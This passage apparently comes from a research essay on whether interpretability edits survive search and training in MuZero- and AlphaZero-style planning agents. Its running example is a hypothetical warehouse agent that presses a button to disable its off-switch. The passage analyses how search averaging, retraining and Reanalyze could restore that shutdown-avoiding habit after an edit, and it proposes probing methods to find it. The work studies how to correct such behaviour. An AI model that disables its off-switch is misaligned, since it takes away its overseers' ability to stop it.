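In the third row, the search has the right values, but going straight is better by only 0.05 and the old prior still favours disabling. Going straight would take the lead only after about 2,000 simulations. A researcher who looked only at the agent's choice before then could mistake this for a failed edit, so it is better to inspect the values in the search tree as well.

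### Which errors a search averages out

The search might also dilute an edit to the values, since Q is an average over many simulated states. Guei and colleagues found that averaging reduces some of MuZero's errors. They compared the values that MuZero predicts for simulated states with the values it gives when it observes the corresponding real states. In Go, the error of a single simulated value grew with the length of the simulation, but averages over 15 or 30 steps were much more accurate because overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled.

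In Pong, averaging made almost no difference. The simulated values were consistently too high or consistently too low, within a limited range. The researchers explain the contrast by writing each simulated value for an action as its true value μ plus an error δ. The average over n simulations is

$$\bar{X} = \mu + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\delta_t.$$

The search still converges on the best action if the errors average out to zero, but if every error includes the same shift b, the average does too, no matter how many simulations the search runs.

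An edit that raises every value in the corridor by 0.45 is a shift of this kind, so it should persist, but it has to apply wherever the search evaluates a state. If it changed only the first simulated state in the corridor, the average over 100 states would rise only from 0.3 to 0.3045. In MuZero, a steering vector computed from real observations might have the intended effect on the first few simulated states and an unpredictable effect on states deeper in the tree. The search would then average out part of the edit as if it were noise.

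Experiments with a different game also suggest that a search doesn't remove every error in its value estimates. *Searching Beyond the Data* (2026) studies programs that choose teams for a multiplayer battle game. Replacing the learned value function with the true one improved the search's results by 1.6 points on average and by up to 6 points in some simulated worlds. The errors caused the search to miss good choices but did not inflate its estimates of the results.

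More simulations can make an agent play worse. Guei and colleagues measured playing strength relative to a search with 400 simulations. Go and Gomoku agents improved with larger searches, and the Pong agent stayed the same. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance dropped once the searches reached thousands of simulations, possibly because errors had built up in the long simulated sequences. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that performance across Atari games levelled off at around 100 simulations and then fell slightly. In Go, their agent benefited from searches up to a hundred times longer than those in training.

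If an edited warehouse agent started pressing the button again in a huge search, the cause might therefore be a poor model rather than a failed edit. Running the unedited agent with the same number of simulations in warehouses without an off-switch would show whether its planning also gets worse.

MuZero's model is inaccurate for actions the agent rarely takes, which may also limit how far a search can overturn an edited prior. When He and colleagues ran the search in Breakout without the learned value function, more simulations helped the agent but never made it better than the prior alone. This limit does little to protect an edit in the warehouse, because an agent that has pressed the button throughout training knows that route well and is unfamiliar with the corridor. Its model should therefore predict the value of disabling accurately.

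### Training on search results

AlphaZero and MuZero also use the search to train the network. After each search, the training program adjusts the prior, which is the network's first guess, towards the share of visits each action received. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) notes that this improves the policy if the value estimates are accurate enough.

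This can quickly reverse an edit to the prior. In the example, a search with 800 simulations visits the disabling action 717 times, so the training target for its prior is 0.90. If the network learned to match that target, one round of training would undo nearly the whole edit. The agent wouldn't need any new experience of being interrupted, because the unedited values already favour disabling. MuZero's *Reanalyze* version reruns the search on old games to produce new targets. Keeping the agent away from the off-switch would therefore not be enough to protect the edit.

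With 50 simulations, training has the opposite effect. The search spends all its visits on going straight, so the target for disabling is 0 and training strengthens the edit. Grill and colleagues describe this as a weakness of AlphaZero, since the target can't improve for an action that the search never tries. If the prior for disabling fell to 0.001, the search would need about 60,000 simulations to try it once. However, AlphaZero and MuZero add random noise to the prior during training in board games to encourage exploration. If the noise raised the prior for disabling in a single search, that search might find the value of disabling.

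If a researcher has edited both the values and the dynamics, training on the search results weakens the old habit without a separate edit to the prior. Starting from the third row of the table, the training target for going straight is 221/800, or 28%. After the network has learned to match this target, going straight gets about 55% of the visits in the next search.

But continued training would also wear away the edits to the values and the dynamics, because the tile still stops the agent. This could happen slowly in MuZero. For Atari games, its value target adds the rewards from the next few steps to the search's estimate of the rest. In the original warehouse, the edited search values the tile at 47. If targets include five real rewards, the target for an agent stuck there is −5 + 47 = 42, ignoring discounting. The edit would fade over many rounds, so a test shortly after training resumed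 could miss the change. In board games the target is the final result, which would correct the value faster.

### Concepts that appear in the search first

Lovering and colleagues saw knowledge move from the search into the network when they studied AlphaZero on the board game Hex. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board, and certain patterns of pieces guarantee a connection. At 21 stages of training, the researchers probed for nine concepts, most of them such patterns, and tested whether the agent could use the patterns to win.

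The agent with search began to pass these tests before the policy network did on its own. Its play also improved by 5% over its starting level before the probes did. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the search discovers the patterns and the network picks them up as it learns to match the search. They did not test this by changing activations, so their only evidence is the timing.

In a warehouse version of AlphaZero, the search could likewise find the button's effect by applying the simulator's rules before the network represented that effect. A failed probe at that stage would not mean the agent ignored its off-switch. Erasing the representation later wouldn't be enough, because the network could relearn it from the search results.

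The Hex network also stored patterns in different layers depending on how soon they mattered. Probes worked best in the last layers for patterns that could win the game immediately, and in the middle layers for patterns that were only useful later. A planning agent might likewise store an interruption tile one step away in later layers than one at the far end of the warehouse, so a researcher should look for both.

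### Comparing branches of the search

A search tree contains futures that the agent considered and rejected, which makes it a useful source of examples. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) used such examples to look for new chess concepts in AlphaZero. For each position, they compared the search's preferred line of play with worse lines, which had a value at least 0.20 lower, at least 10% fewer visits, or both. The lines were 5 or 10 moves deep.

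They then looked for a vector v that would separate the two kinds of line at every step. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activations in the better and the worse line, the condition is

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every step } t.$$

The method chooses a vector that satisfies the inequality and has a small sum of absolute values, so that the vector relies on few activations. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that *avoid* something, such as losing a piece. An agent's plan to go to the button to avoid being stopped would fall into this group.

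On held-out positions with known labels, the vectors satisfied the condition 99% of the time for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for strategic themes and 76% for concepts from the engine Stockfish. To find new concepts, Schut and colleagues removed 97.6% of the candidate vectors, keeping only those whose example positions helped a weaker version of AlphaZero choose the right moves in other positions with the same concept. Four grandmasters then studied examples of the remaining concepts, and their scores on new puzzles rose by 6 to 42 percentage points. Each grandmaster saw only 36 to 48 puzzles, and the study had no comparison group, so some of the gain could reflect practice or easier puzzles.

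The researchers also pushed the activations towards vectors for known strategic themes. This helped the network solve puzzles on those themes, so the vectors can influence its choice of move. However, the researchers measured only the policy output, without search. As the worked example shows, a search of 800 simulations may undo a change in the policy output.

For an off-switch, comparing the agent's preferred and rejected routes would be too crude. One route goes past the button and the other enters the corridor, so a vector could separate them by location or value alone. It would be better to compare two simulated branches with the same actions, where the tile holds the agent in one and lets it through in the other. The researcher would look for the smallest vector that satisfies

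$$v \cdot \left(z_t^{\text{held}} - z_t^{\text{free}}\right) \ge 1$$

at every step after the agent reaches the tile. The 1 rules out the useless answer v = 0. An AlphaZero-style simulator could produce both branches easily. The original MuZero could not, because it blends the two outcomes into one state.

The two branches still differ in more than the interruption. The held agent expects less reward, so the researcher would again need the lava control. The held agent also stays in one place, so the researcher would need branches in which an agent repeatedly walks into a wall to test whether the vector only detects standing still. Shuffling the labels is especially important here because an AlphaZero layer has so many activations that some vector would almost always fit a few hundred comparisons, even with meaningless labels. Only a vector fitted to the real labels should keep working on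 new floor plans.

The researcher could then remove that direction from every simulated state and run the full search with 50, 800 and several thousand simulations. If the edit changed the agent's model of interruption, the average value of the corridor branch should rise from −28.5 to about 43 in all three searches, and the branches through lava should keep their old values.
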